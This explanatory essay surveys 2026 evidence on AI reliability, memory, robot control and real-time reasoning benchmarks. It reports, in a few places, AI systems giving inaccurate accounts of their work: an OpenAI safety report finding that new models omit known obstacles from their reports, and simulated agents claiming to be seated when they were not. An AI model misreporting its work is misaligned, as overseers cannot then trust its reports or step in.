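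In One Useful Thing's *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Ethan Mollick, who studies AI at the Wharton School, says Fable 5.2 is "almost" as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks that people do with a computer. He admits that this excludes physical work, dealing with other people, and most actual jobs. When he gave Fable a tiny keyboard that had light-up keys and no public programming instructions, Fable turned it into a games console at the first attempt. But he finds important areas where it falls well behind people, and says these gaps are harder to describe now that they no longer come from simple mistakes.

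### Reliability over long work

Success rates on single tasks can give a misleading impression of how a system would do in a job. If a system completes four-fifths of its tasks, a project made up of five such tasks in a row will succeed only about a third of the time (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33) if nobody catches the errors.

METR's "time horizon" shows how much the required reliability matters. METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, then runs a model on the same tasks and fits a curve to the results. In simplified form, the model's chance of success on a task that takes a person time *t* is 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^β). Here *h* is the 50% horizon, the task length at which the model succeeds half the time, and β controls how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. If β is 1, the model has an 80% chance of success on tasks a quarter as long as *h*.

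In 2025, METR found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a time horizon of about an hour at 50% reliability and about 15 minutes at 80%. The horizon is the length of task a model can complete at a given reliability, measured by how long the task would take a person, not by how long the model can keep working. The best models of 2026 have far longer horizons, but METR has too few long tasks to measure them precisely. A longer 50% horizon doesn't mean that a model is dependable on tasks of that length, since by definition it fails half of them.

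Repeating the same task is another way to measure reliability. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, and IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) reports the company's result on a test of financial and business analysis. The model answered 62.5% of the questions correctly on all five of its attempts. Its average accuracy on a single attempt must have been at least that high, and could have been as high as 92.5% if it got each of the other questions right four times out of five. Even then, it would have answered more than a third of the questions incorrectly at least once in five attempts.

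Anthropic says that Fable 5.2 spent eight days building an operating system from an empty folder, coordinating more than 1,000 subordinate agents, and that the result starts up on a laptop. This suggests that a system can sustain a large project for a week, but Anthropic chose the example, and a single success doesn't show how many similar attempts would fail.

On projects of this size, people depend on the system to tell them what went wrong. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, by thezvi, quotes OpenAI's safety report, which found the new models more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave out known obstacles when reporting on their work. Hiding a problem can do more damage than failing to solve it, because nobody else knows to step in.

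Models also still give false answers to questions they should decline to answer. In OpenAI's internal test, the hallucination rate fell from 12.2% for Sol to 4.2% for GPT-6 Astra, while Live Science reports that Artificial Analysis measured a fall from 92% to 51%. The two tests evidently measure different things. Artificial Analysis normally reports false answers as a share of all the questions a model doesn't answer correctly, including those it declines to answer. If it did so here, Astra declines much more often than Sol when it doesn't have the correct answer, but still gives a false one about half the time.

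### Learning that lasts

Astra learned each ARC-AGI-3 game quickly, but it did not have to remember anything after the game ended. The human testers attempted about nine games in a 90-minute session and could apply what they learned in earlier games to later ones. Even a perfect score would not show that Astra can do this. A language model's training normally ends before its release, and its conversations do not change the trained network. This is largely why Hendrycks and colleagues gave GPT-5 no points for storing long-term memories.

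Developers are trying to fill the gap with better harnesses. OpenAI says that Astra can now keep notes during long programming jobs in Codex and search earlier parts of the record that no longer fit in its context window. For example, it might look up on Friday why a repair failed on Monday. Whether this amounts to learning depends on what there is to learn. A new employee can write down the door code and each client's preferences, but would find it much harder to write down how to tell from a client's voice that he is about to cancel.

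Results on ARC-AGI-3 are some evidence that notes leave out a lot. Astra scored 62.7% when it had only its own notes, and solved almost everything when it could also keep its reasoning. Better note-taking might close part of that gap. But if notes lose so much within a single game, they are probably a poor substitute for what a person learns in a year on the job.

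## How current systems do on physical tasks

In an ARC-AGI-3 game, GPT-6 Astra only has to choose a move, because the game carries it out perfectly. A robot also has to carry out the moves it chooses. Developers have two main ways of turning an AI model's decisions into movement, and they fail in different circumstances.

### Planners and movement models

One way to have a language model control a robot is to give it a set of commands, such as "drive forward half a metre", "turn left 45 degrees" and "take a photo". After each command, the model receives a new picture or message and chooses what to do next. It can also write a program that combines commands, such as one that turns the robot until something green appears in the camera image. Ordinary robot software calculates how fast to spin each wheel.

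A language model used like this is a planner. It can draw on everything it learned from text and pictures, including that butter belongs in the fridge, but the robot can only perform actions it has commands for. Nobody has written a good command for "fold this shirt", because the right movement depends on how the cloth is lying at each moment.

The alternative is a vision-language-action model, which turns camera images and an instruction directly into robot movements. Developers usually start with a model that already handles pictures and text, then train it on recordings of people guiding a robot or a handheld gripper through a task. Each recording pairs camera images with the gripper's movements, and the model learns to predict the movements. The trained model, which roboticists call a policy, can fold a shirt without anyone having described the folding in code, but it may do badly when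 a scene differs from the recordings.

Many robots combine a planner with a model that controls movement. *Native Video-Action Pretraining for Generalizable Robot Control* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes one such system, LingBot-VA 2.0. Its planner analyzes the scene about twice a second and writes a short instruction, such as "Pick up the red bottle on the table", with a fuller description of the movement and the surroundings. The movement model uses the latest instruction and description whenever it starts a new short sequence of movements, and the system can issue up to 225 movement commands a second. Meanwhile, the planner checks whether the current step is finished and, if so, writes the next instruction. Unlike a standard vision-language-action model, LingBot's movement model also predicts what the camera will see next.

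*Butter-Bench* (Sharrock, Petersson and colleagues, 2025) reports that Figure and Google DeepMind divide the work between a planner and a movement model in much the same way. This division makes failures hard to diagnose. If the bottle is still on the table, the planner may have named the wrong object or moved on too early, or the movement model may have missed. Researchers have to test the two parts separately to find out which is at fault.

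### Passing the butter

Sharrock and colleagues tested language models as robot planners. To make movement easy, they used a small wheeled robot with a camera and a laser scanner but no arm. The robot's own software mapped its surroundings and steered around obstacles, so the model only had to choose commands and exchange messages with people.

The robot's task was to deliver butter. In one test, it had to find some packages near the exit, and in another, work out which bag probably held the butter. Other tests checked whether the robot noticed that the recipient had left their usual place, waited for them to confirm they had taken the butter, and could split a long route into stretches of at most four metres. In a final test, it had to complete the whole delivery in 15 minutes.

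Each model attempted each test five times. Gemini 2.5 Pro did best, completing 40% of its attempts, followed by Claude Opus 4.1 with 37% and GPT-5 with 30%. Three people who controlled the same robot through a web page, without knowing the tasks or the layout beforehand, averaged 95%.

The models failed in very different ways. Opus 4.1 turned too far while inspecting the bags, overcorrected, and gave up with the message "I'm lost!" On the route-planning test, models tended to pick points in a straight line to the target, ignoring the walls. Opus 4.1 still passed three out of five times, but Sharrock and colleagues put this down to luck, because repeated failed attempts let the robot drift around the corner. These are failures of spatial reasoning, which most people would count as part of intelligence.

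Failing to wait is less serious. Grok 4 announced that it had delivered the butter and set off for its charger six seconds later. The models waited properly in only 10% of attempts, but people did so in only 67%, so apparently one of the three people also left too soon. A developer could probably fix much of this with one more line of instructions. It would be harder to write instructions for every case like the missing recipient, whose absence none of the six models ever noticed.

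### The robot dog and the beach ball

Those models are now more than a year old, and a later experiment suggests that planners have improved a lot. In August 2025, Anthropic randomly divided eight of its researchers, none of them robotics experts, into two teams and asked them to program a four-legged robot to fetch beach balls. According to Anthropic's *Project Fetch* (2025), the team with access to Claude took about half as long as the other team, and only that team made substantial progress towards getting the robot to fetch a ball by itself.

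*Project Fetch: Phase two* (Ilie, Freeman and Troy, 2026) reports that before that experiment, Anthropic also tested whether Opus 4.1 could do the tasks without people, and it could not. Jack Clark reports in *Import AI 466* that by May 2026, Opus 4.7 completed all but one of the tasks alone in 9 minutes and 35 seconds, whereas the people working with Claude had taken 181 minutes. Clark is a co-founder of Anthropic, so his account is not independent.

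In the headline, Clark calls this 20 times faster than the human record. The comparison is weak because the two times may not cover the same tasks, and the people were beginners who had to learn how the robot worked. But Claude went from completing none of the tasks to completing nearly all of them in nine months, and Anthropic says it had made no concerted effort to make its models better at robotics.

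The task Opus 4.7 failed was bringing the ball back. AI Beat (2026) explains that this required closed-loop control, continually adjusting the robot's movements based on what the camera shows. Opus could get the robot to roughly the right place, but a beach ball rolls away when the robot nudges it, so each nudge changes what the next one should be. People had struggled with this too. Anthropic thinks current Claude models could very likely do it with more time and a better harness.

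The result gives some support to Gordon, the programmer who blamed the harness for language models' inability to make a sandwich, because a general-purpose model learned to use an off-the-shelf robot with its own walking software. In *Project Pilot*, a later test with a flying drone, Anthropic says models are on track to use such robots almost as easily as coding agents use software tools. That seems plausible for robots with good built-in commands, but making a sandwich is more like the ball task, because bread and peanut butter also move when touched.

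### Ten models in simulated worlds

*Are Frontier VLM Agents Ready to Be Robot Generalists?* (Huang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) compares ten recent models on the Embodied Agent Arena, a set of 1,000 cases. Three of its five parts test perception, with questions about distances, spatial relations and where to hold an object. In the planning part, the model has to use ready-made operations to complete 157 procedures, such as heating an object and putting it in the right place. In the manipulation part, it has to control a robot arm and gripper in 182 tasks, often by writing short programs.

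The planning and manipulation tasks take place in software. The household chores are set in simulated homes such as ALFRED, the science experiments take place in a laboratory described only in text, and the robot-arm tasks run in simulators such as CALVIN, RLBench and RoboTwin. Some of the perception tests use real photographs.

| Model | Spatial questions answered correctly | Planning tasks completed | Manipulation tasks completed |
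|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 69.4% | 80.3% | 41.8% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 71.6% | 70.1% | 44.0% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 67.5% | 48.4% | 47.8% |
| Qwen-Max | 68.9% | 36.9% | 9.3% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 51.6% | 31.2% | 20.9% |

Qwen-Max answered spatial questions almost as well as Astra but completed less than half as many planning tasks and less than a quarter as many manipulation tasks. How well a model answers questions about a scene is evidently a poor guide to how well it can act in it. This is some evidence against the view that a written test would reveal the same abilities as these tasks do. However, some of Qwen-Max's failures had little to do with the physical world. On the CALVIN tasks, nearly half of its turns contained syntax errors, so the programs in those turns never ran.

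The exact scores depend on which tasks are included and how they are weighted. Excluding the text-based laboratory and a set of household tasks described in symbols lowers Astra's planning score to 66.7%. Opus 5.5 leads Gemini 4 Argon at manipulation when every task counts equally, but Gemini leads by 47.4% to 44.5% when each of the thirteen collections of tasks counts equally. Each model attempted each of these tasks only once.

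Some failures came from choosing the wrong target. In one chore, DeepSeek cleaned a bar of soap and put it in the bathtub, but the simulator treats the tub and its basin as separate locations, and the soap had to go in the basin. Gemini 3.8 Flash made the same mistake, then picked up the soap and moved it. The distinction is arguably too fine, but a real robot that left the soap on the rim of the tub would also have to notice its mistake.

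Models also stopped before finishing. All ten failed each of eight tasks that required them to make a simulated body sit down. In one, Gemini 4 Argon and DeepSeek each approached a couch, issued the command to sit, reported that they were seated and stopped, but the simulator's check showed that they weren't.

The systems also had trouble handling objects. DeepSeek brought a gripper within 2.8 millimetres of its chosen position above a ball, but the ball shifted away and DeepSeek never got hold of it. Opus 5.5 could pick up and stack cubes but failed to plug in a charger, which had to be within 5 millimetres and about 11 degrees of the correct position and angle.

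Errors also accumulate over several steps. In CALVIN, a model must reach five goals in a row, each starting from the state the last one left behind. Opus 5.5 reached the first goal in at least seven of its ten attempts, but the third in only four. Across all ten models, 65 attempts had programming errors. The models got their code running again in 62 of them but completed the full sequence in only three, so bugs were usually not the only obstacle.

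### Real robot arms

Simulators leave out loose screws, worn motors and cloth that bunches up unexpectedly, so tests of movement models on real hardware are particularly useful. *VLA-REPLICA* (Huang, Zhang et al., 2026) describes a hardware test that other laboratories can copy for about $1,050. It uses a $200 arm inside a photographer's light box. A person guided the arm through each of ten tasks fifty times, and the researchers used the 500 recordings to train seven movement models.

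The researchers first tested each policy on ten tasks it had practised, with the objects in different positions. For eight of the tasks, they then changed the objects' colours or shapes, or the number of times the robot had to repeat an action. π0.5, a vision-language-action model from the American company Physical Intelligence, did best in both settings. It succeeded in 54% of attempts at the ten original tasks. On the eight tasks tested both ways, its success rate fell from 55% to 35% with these changes.

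The drop in success varied by task. π0.5 folded a towel five times out of five in familiar colours and four out of five in a new one. It did much worse on three tasks that required repeating an action a set number of times, succeeding in 5 of 15 attempts with familiar numbers and 2 of 15 with unfamiliar ones. When the researchers asked for an unfamiliar number of shakes of pepper, the policies kept shaking and never put the pepper down.

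When a robot must shake something a set number of times, a policy that acts only on the current observation can't distinguish the second shake from the fourth. The robot may perform each shake well, but it has no memory of what it has already done. A planner could keep count, but only if it could detect when each shake ended.

With five attempts per task, a policy that succeeds four times could plausibly have a true success rate anywhere from about 30% to 99%. *Active Real-World Factor-Based Evaluation for Generalist Robot Policies* (Liao, Cui and colleagues, 2026) reports that most tests use fewer than 15 attempts per task and vary only a few conditions. It also reports that policies usually cope worse with a moved camera or different starting positions than with new lighting. A test with a fixed camera in a light box therefore leaves out changes in camera position, one of the main things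 that might cause failures in a home.

*Xiaomi-Robotics-1* (Xiaomi Robotics, 2026) reports better results in more varied places. The company tested its policy on four kinds of task included in the policy's training: putting away shoes, packing a bag, organising a table and tidying a sofa. The homes and objects were new to the policy, and the largest version succeeded in 79% of attempts.

Xiaomi trained its policy on four new tasks, including refilling a printer and loading a washing machine, using an average of less than ten hours of recordings per task. The policy then succeeded 75% of the time, compared with 40% for π0.5. Ten hours of recordings is a modest amount for a company, but a person usually needs only a few minutes to refill an unfamiliar printer. The policy also struggled to combine skills. In a test in simulated kitchens, it completed 80% of single-step tasks but only 32% of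 multi-step tasks that it had not practised, though 32% was by far the best result among the ten policies compared.

### Folding laundry

The highest figures come from companies that have concentrated on particular jobs. In July 2026 the start-up Sunday announced a model for its home robot, Memo. Sunday's *ACT-2 Preview* (2026) describes the model as the final step towards deploying fully autonomous robots in homes. Clark reports that Memo succeeded at folding clothes 99.1% of the time, with 778 successful folds across nine types of garment, which implies about seven failures. Blouses were harder than T-shirts, but the robot still folded more than 90% of them. According to humanoid.guide's *Sunday declares laundry “solved”* (2026), the company says Memo can do this in homes it has never seen.

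Another company, Generalist, has reported a figure similar to Sunday's, according to Ars Technica's *From folding boxes to fixing vacuums, GEN-1 robotics model hits 99% reliability* (2026).

| Test | What was unfamiliar | Best policy | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| VLA-REPLICA, ten practised tasks | Positions of objects | π0.5 | 54% |
| VLA-REPLICA, eight altered tasks | Colours, shapes or number of repetitions | π0.5 | 35% |
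| Xiaomi's four practised tasks | Homes and objects | Xiaomi-Robotics-1 | 79% |
| Xiaomi's four new tasks | The task, before extra training | Xiaomi-Robotics-1 | 75% |
| Sunday's laundry folding | Homes | ACT-2 | 99.1% |

Sunday and Xiaomi tested their own robots, while most of the policies tested in VLA-REPLICA came from elsewhere. Sunday also chose the task and decided what counted as a successful fold, but it reports hundreds of folds, so its results are unlikely to be luck. The VLA-REPLICA scores probably understate what π0.5 can do with a better arm and more recordings.

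If Sunday's figure is right, current methods can make a robot reliable at a job that roboticists long considered very hard. The figure is weaker evidence of general ability, which depends on how much work it takes to teach the robot another job. Sunday says its model can learn new behaviours from a single demonstration and is already learning to fasten zips, vacuum and prepare coffee, but that doesn't show it can do these tasks reliably in unfamiliar homes.

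Whether a 99.1% success rate is good enough also depends on the job. A robot with that rate has about an 83% chance of folding 20 garments without a mistake (0.991²⁰ ≈ 0.83), and its owner can refold a badly folded shirt in a few seconds. The same failure rate would be alarming in a robot that helps people out of bed.

### Driverless cars

Driving is a physical task where mistakes can kill, and driverless cars already do it commercially. Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, has carried members of the public without anyone in the driver's seat since 2020, first around Phoenix and later in several other American cities. In 2025, Kristofer Kusano and colleagues at Waymo compared 56.7 million miles of this driving with human driving in the same areas and found that Waymo's cars had far fewer crashes that caused injuries. This was again a company assessing its own product, but American regulators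 require it to report crashes, so serious ones are hard to leave out.

The cars are nevertheless narrow systems. They still rely on detailed premade maps, and remote staff can advise a car in situations it can't handle. The same software couldn't load a dishwasher, even if engineers connected it to a robot arm. The grid proposed by Morris and colleagues doesn't count physical tasks, but if it did, a car like this would be an excellent narrow system.

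Driving also avoids much of what makes household work difficult. A car mostly has to avoid touching things, while a robot that folds clothes has to handle material that changes shape when touched. Car makers had already spent a century making steering and brakes reliable, and fleets of cars could record millions of miles of driving. When developers began training household robots, they had no comparable supply of cheap, dependable robot hands or recordings of their work.

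### Planner, movement model, hardware or data

One way to test whether hardware is to blame for a robot's failures is to have a person control the robot. People using the Butter-Bench robot scored 95%, so its wheels and camera do not explain the models' low scores. The $200 arm in VLA-REPLICA can also do its tasks, since a person steering it recorded fifty demonstrations of each one, including the block-stacking that π0.5 usually failed. Better hardware might still help a policy by making small errors less likely to cause failure.

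This weakens Hendrycks and colleagues' case for leaving out motor skill, because success on these tests depended mostly on the robots' software rather than their hardware. But the evidence is selective. Researchers can only record demonstrations of tasks their robots can do, so they rarely test tasks for which the hardware is inadequate, such as feeling for a coin in a pocket when the robot lacks sensitive fingertips.

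There is also strong evidence that a lack of data limits performance. Xiaomi Robotics kept the robots and policy design the same and varied only the hours of handheld-gripper recordings used in early training. Without these recordings, the policy succeeded in 26% of attempts in unfamiliar homes. Its success rate rose to 53% with about 2,500 hours and 75% with about 20,000. Making the policy about four times larger also raised its success rate, from 61% to 79%, but Xiaomi concluded from its measurements of prediction errors that data was the main bottleneck.

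How much data a system needs depends on how well it learns. By about the age of five, a child has been awake for roughly 20,000 hours, many of them spent without using their hands, and can put shoes away in an unfamiliar house. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because people start with brains shaped by evolution, but it suggests that a better learning method could let systems learn much more from the existing recordings.

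*LIBERO-MAX* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) uses a simulated test to isolate a weakness in the movement models themselves. The researchers ran each attempt twice, with identical movements up to a certain point, then changed one thing in the second run, such as the position of the target or the camera. All fourteen models did worse after the change, and the success rate of the best one fell from 80.3% to 66.9%. Moving objects or disrupting the camera's view did much more damage than changing the lighting or adding clutter. Slow reactions may explain part of the loss, but making the models look at the scene more often did not eliminate it.

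How much the planner contributes depends on the system. In 2025 Sharrock and colleagues argued that movement models were the bottleneck in demonstrations such as unloading a dishwasher. They noted that Figure used a planner with only 7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), far fewer than the leading language models have. Figure might have chosen a larger planner if better planning would have helped much, although a small one also responds faster.

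The Embodied Agent Arena results fit this explanation for Astra, which did much better at planning than at manipulation, but not for Opus 5.5, which did about equally well at both. The two sets of tasks differ in difficulty, so the scores can't show exactly how much either ability limits a model. A fairer test would try several planners with the same movement model on the same chores, then keep the best planner and change the movement model. If a better planner made little difference to whether the robot finished the chores, the remaining problem would be more in movement than in planning.

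## Whether speed counts, and how current systems do in real time

GPT-6 Astra can control a robot arm, but slowly. *Large Multimodal Models for Direct Robot Control* (2026) reports that it took nearly eight minutes per attempt in one set of simulated tasks, about nine times as long as models trained specifically to control robots. The delay does no harm if the robot is stacking cubes, but even a hundredth of it is too long if a cup is sliding off a tray. People who agree on these facts still disagree about whether the delay counts against Astra's intelligence or only against the computers that run it.

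### A slow computer or poor timing

One side says that slowness comes from how a company runs a model, since latency depends on the chips, how many customers share them and how far the data travels. If OpenAI moved Astra to chips ten times as fast, the same model would start winning games it had lost the day before, but it would be odd to say that it had become more intelligent. Burnell and colleagues leave speed off their list of faculties largely for this reason, although Hendrycks and colleagues give speed a tenth of their points.

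The other side says that timing involves decisions, which a system can make well or badly. *Finding the Time to Think* (2026) states the problem formally. The environment advances by one frame at fixed intervals, whatever the agent is doing. At each frame it applies the action the agent has submitted or, if there is none, a default, which is typically to do nothing. The goal is the same as in an ordinary turn-based task, but the environment keeps changing while the agent thinks, so the agent has to decide how many frames each piece of thinking is worth.

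This calls for at least two skills. One is knowing how long to think. A driver can compare three routes home while waiting at a red light, but not when brake lights come on ahead. The other is acting on information that will be out of date by the time the action takes effect. A goalkeeper dives to where the ball will be, and an agent that knows it needs four seconds to respond could similarly plan for the situation it expects four seconds later.

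*Learning to Reason in Real-Time* (Schneider, Schneider et al., 2026) calls the ability to reason in real time inseparable from the ability to operate successfully in the world. That claim is too strong for mathematicians, who can usually do their jobs without reasoning in real time, but it seems right for nurses and drivers.

A time limit alone does not make a task real-time in this sense. For example, Richard Ngo has proposed comparing AI systems with experts who have a fixed amount of time, but the task can stay the same while the experts work.

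Both sides can be partly right, because a system's delay depends on how much thinking it does and how long each piece takes. The model largely determines the amount of thinking, and the hardware determines the time per piece. Researchers can partly separate the two factors by counting tokens, the short pieces of text a language model generates one at a time, including in its private reasoning.

### Three clocks

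*Realtime-Bench* (Tang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) used token counts this way in a test with 50 tasks, 30 on imitation websites and 20 in browser games. In one web task, a live auction, the model has to place the winning bid before time runs out without going over $3,600. In one game, it steers a growing snake towards five apples. The model receives a screenshot once a second, with labels on the things it can click, and replies with an action such as a click or a key press.

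Tang and colleagues ran these tasks with three different clocks:

- With the **wall clock**, the task continues at its normal speed while the model works. Every delay in producing a response counts, including delays in the network.
- With the **paused clock**, the task freezes until the model has chosen an action, so thinking costs nothing.
- With the **token clock**, the task advances according to how many tokens the model generated, however long the computer really took.

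On the token clock, the delay in seconds is Δt = n/κ, where n is the number of tokens the model generates before acting and κ is the number of tokens that use up one second of task time. The main tests set κ at 64. A model that generates 640 tokens therefore acts 10 seconds after the screenshot it is responding to and misses about nine newer ones. A model that generates 32 tokens acts after half a second.

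Tang and colleagues tested 12 models with time measured by the wall clock, most of them at both low and high reasoning effort. Astra had the highest score in a single run, 44%, which it reached at both settings. At high effort, it averaged 42.7% over three runs and solved 36% of the tasks in all three. The 36% figure matters more for an auction, which allows only one chance to bid. Gemini 3.8 Flash came next, averaging 27.3% at low effort, and Claude Fable 5.1 averaged about 16%.

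Speed alone doesn't explain this ranking. Astra took between three and four seconds per decision. Jev, a decision model from TypeSafe, took less than half a second because it chooses from a list of options instead of writing text. But Jev averaged only 12%. That figure apparently counts the 20 games as failures, although Jev never played them because it can't take in screenshots. On the web tasks alone, its success rate would be about 20%, compared with 52.2% for Astra.

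### What the gaps between the clocks show

Tang and colleagues ran six of the models with all three clocks. The results for two of them show how much the clock matters:

| Model and reasoning effort | Paused clock | Token clock | Wall clock, first run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5, low | 62% | 44% | 18% |
| Claude Opus 5, high | 70% | 30% | 14% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, low | 60% | 54% | 28% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, high | 70% | 34% | 24% |

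At high effort, Opus 5 completed 70% of the tasks when the clock paused while it was thinking. It could understand most of the tasks and choose suitable actions, and thinking time did not cause its failures on the remaining tasks. Its score fell to 30% under the token clock because of how much it wrote before acting, at a speed that Tang and colleagues set the same for every model. It fell further, to 14%, under actual serving conditions, which include delays that the token clock ignores, such as network delays and the time needed to process each screenshot.

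Opus scored 56 points lower on the wall clock than on the paused clock, and 40 points lower on the token clock. The loss on the token clock may support the view that timing is part of intelligence, but its size depends on the hardware speed that the clock assumes. When Tang and colleagues varied that speed for Opus at low effort, it completed 30% of the tasks at 32 tokens per second, 44% at 64, 56% at 128 and 62% when tokens took no time. On fast enough hardware, the token clock would give the same results as the paused clock. How much of the loss to attribute to Opus therefore depends on how fast its hardware ought to be.

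Comparing low effort with high effort gives better evidence about timing. When thinking time didn't count, high effort raised Opus's success rate from 62% to 70%. On the token clock, it lowered the rate from 44% to 30%. The model and the assumed speed were the same, so Opus apparently lost more from the delay than it gained from the extra thought. The researchers chose the effort setting, so the result is partly due to them, but a model with a good sense of time would keep an urgent decision short even when told to think hard. By contrast, Kimi K3, a Chinese model, improved from 24% to 36% on the token clock when it thought more.

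Serving speed affects how models compare. GPT-Realtime-2, which OpenAI designed for live use, came third of the six models on the wall clock at high effort but fifth on the token clock. Some of its success seems to come from fast serving rather than better decisions.

Some failures fit either explanation. In a board game with ten seconds per move, Gemini 3.8 Flash noted the deadline but kept rechecking coordinates until 12.5 seconds had passed. It would have met the deadline on a computer a third faster, or by stopping sooner.

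GPT-5.6 Sol made an error that a faster computer would not have prevented. It closed bookings for two cancelled cruises, but an update then reopened bookings for one of them. Six seconds later, Sol received a screenshot showing the change. It waited ten seconds and moved on without closing the bookings again, so customers could still book a cruise that wasn't going to sail.

Tang and colleagues had Astra sort 2,326 failures on the wall clock by their main cause:

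| Main cause of failure | Share of failures |
|---|---|
| Thought for too long | 19.0% |
| Acted when it should have waited, or waited when it should have acted | 13.0% |
| Lost track of a change | 9.0% |
| Other causes, such as misplaced clicks and unfinished attempts | 59.0% |

These shares are rough, because an AI model assigned the causes and could choose only one for each failure. The "other causes" category also includes attempts left unfinished because of slow serving. The three models with no adjustable reasoning effort, including Jev, almost never thought for too long. But 26% of their failures came from acting or waiting at the wrong moment, about twice the share for the other models.

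### How people did on the same tasks

Tang and colleagues also recruited 27 people online, and five of them attempted each task with a mouse and keyboard. They could read the instructions for as long as they liked before starting the clock.

| | 30 web tasks | 20 games | All 50 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best AI result | 52.2% | 31.7% | 44% |
| People | 7.3% | 72.0% | 33% |

The last column weights each kind of task by how many there are. For AI, this gives (30 × 52.2 + 20 × 31.7)/50 ≈ 44%, and for people (30 × 7.3 + 20 × 72.0)/50 ≈ 33%. The AI row may combine results from two different systems, which would make its average slightly too high. Astra at high effort scored the 52.2%, but its overall average of 42.7% implies that it completed only about 28% of the games, less than the 31.7% used here.

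In the real-time tests, people did far better than AI in games, and AI led by even more on websites. AI had the higher pooled score, but that result depends on the researchers' choice of tasks. With 20 web tasks and 30 games, and the same success rates, people would have led by about 46% to 40%.

The human score on web tasks is surprisingly low, equivalent to 11 successes in 150 attempts. Tang and colleagues suggest that people needed longer to understand unfamiliar rules, while the models could interpret detailed instructions quickly. Someone who manages cruise bookings every day would probably do much better than a volunteer trying it for the first time. In the games, people acted every 0.87 seconds on average, while the AI systems took between 2.9 and 11.1 seconds. Many of the volunteers had presumably played Snake before, which would also have helped them.

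### Slowing the world down

If slowness is the main problem, then slowing the task down should help about as much as speeding the computer up. Aggarwal and Welleck (2026), in *Gym-Anything-RT*, tested this with 100 small games that coding agents based on Astra had built and checked. In one, the player enters a code on an on-screen keyboard whose keys keep moving, so a key may no longer be in the same place when the click arrives. Astra played the same games at several speeds with its reasoning set to extra high:

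| Speed of the game | Games Astra passed |
|---|---|
| Normal | 9% |
| 4 times slower | 17% |
| 16 times slower | 48% |
| 64 times slower | 57% |
| Paused while Astra thinks | 75% |

One of the researchers, who hadn't seen the games before, tried 20 of them at normal speed and passed nine, or 45%. Aggarwal and Welleck report that AI agents often need more than ten seconds to choose an action. In a game running 16 times slower, ten seconds of thought takes about 0.6 seconds of game time, which is not far from a person's pace. At that speed, Astra did about as well as the researcher. One person playing 20 games is a small sample, but the result suggests that a much faster computer would remove most of Astra's disadvantage.

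Faster thinking might not close the whole gap between real-time and paused play. When the game ran 64 times slower, ten seconds of thought used up only 0.16 seconds of game time, which is faster than most people can react. But Astra still scored 18 points lower than it did when the game paused. Aggarwal and Welleck suggest that some tasks stay difficult as long as anything is moving. Astra may be failing to allow for stale information, aiming at where a key was instead of where it will be. Aggarwal and Welleck don't break down the remaining failures, so their results don't show whether this is the cause.

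Astra did much better when Aggarwal and Welleck let it write and run code, passing 31% of the games at normal speed. For the moving keyboard, it wrote a program that found each key in the latest screenshot by matching its image, then clicked it within 200 milliseconds. Astra deserves credit for these faster reactions because it wrote the program itself. But this solution works only when a program can reliably pick out what matters on the screen and Astra can work out in advance how the program should respond. Most conversations and many traffic situations don't meet both conditions.

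### A fast player with a slow teacher

Pan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The World Won't Wait*, built a separate test with almost the same name, RealtimeBench. It has 180 tasks in six kinds of game, including Mario, Snake and Tetris. Models read a text description of the game instead of looking at it. Their scores, from 0 to 100, measure progress towards a target rather than the percentage of tasks completed, so they can't be compared with the results from Tang and colleagues.

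| Model | Score when the game pauses | Score when it keeps running | Average response time |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 43.9 | 1.51 | 19.0 seconds |
| Jev | 28.3 | 13.51 | 0.5 seconds |

OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol was clearly the better player when it had time to think, but it made almost no progress when the game kept running while it thought. In Snake, for example, the snake moves every two-thirds of a second and Sol typically took 14 seconds to respond, so the snake had moved about 21 times before Sol's answer arrived. Jev responded quickly enough to play but scored only 13.51. None of the 13 models that Pan and colleagues compared scored more than 16.62 without extra help, and one that was faster than Jev scored 4.42.

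Pan and colleagues then used Sol to teach Jev between games:

1. Jev plays practice tasks at normal speed, and Sol studies what went wrong.
2. Sol returns to saved moments in those games, pauses or slows them, and tries different actions.
3. Sol writes short instructions for Jev, has Jev try them at normal speed, and revises them.
4. Jev keeps the new instructions for a game only if they raise its score on a separate set of tasks.

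After two rounds, Jev's score on tasks that neither model had used for practice rose from 13.51 to 24.19. Sol's only help during these games was its written instructions. One lesson for Mario was to release the jump button before jumping again, and one for Snake was to keep an escape route open instead of chasing food into a dead end. This improvement required practice. When Sol wrote instructions for one round after only reading about Jev's failures, Jev's average score was 13.08, slightly lower than before.

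Sol's slow thinking was useful in a fast game because Sol had done it beforehand, much as a tennis player works on her serve with a coach so that she doesn't have to analyse it during a match. The same instructions also helped other models. StartLux 4B, for example, improved from 12.22 to 25.05.

But the lessons were specific to each game, and Pan and colleagues did not test them on an unfamiliar game. Sol also had to return to saved moments and try again, which isn't possible after a real traffic accident. Even with the instructions, Jev did worse when the games ran in real time than it did without the instructions when the games were paused.

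### Planning and reacting at the same time

A system could also do its slow thinking during the game. *Real-Time Reasoning Agents in Evolving Environments* (Wen, Ye and colleagues, 2025) describes AgileThinker, which runs two language models in parallel. One model plans at length from a snapshot of the game. Towards the end of each step, the other looks at the current situation, reads whatever the planner has written so far, and chooses a move. The plan may be unfinished and slightly out of date, but it can still contain useful advice, such as a warning that going for the nearest apple will trap the snake.

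Wen and colleagues tested AgileThinker in their Real-Time Reasoning Gym, which consists of a road-crossing game, Snake, and a cooking game with a computer-controlled partner. The game advances after a model has generated a set number of tokens. If the model hasn't chosen a move by then, the game makes a default move. In Snake, for example, the snake keeps going in the same direction. Scores run from 0 to 1.

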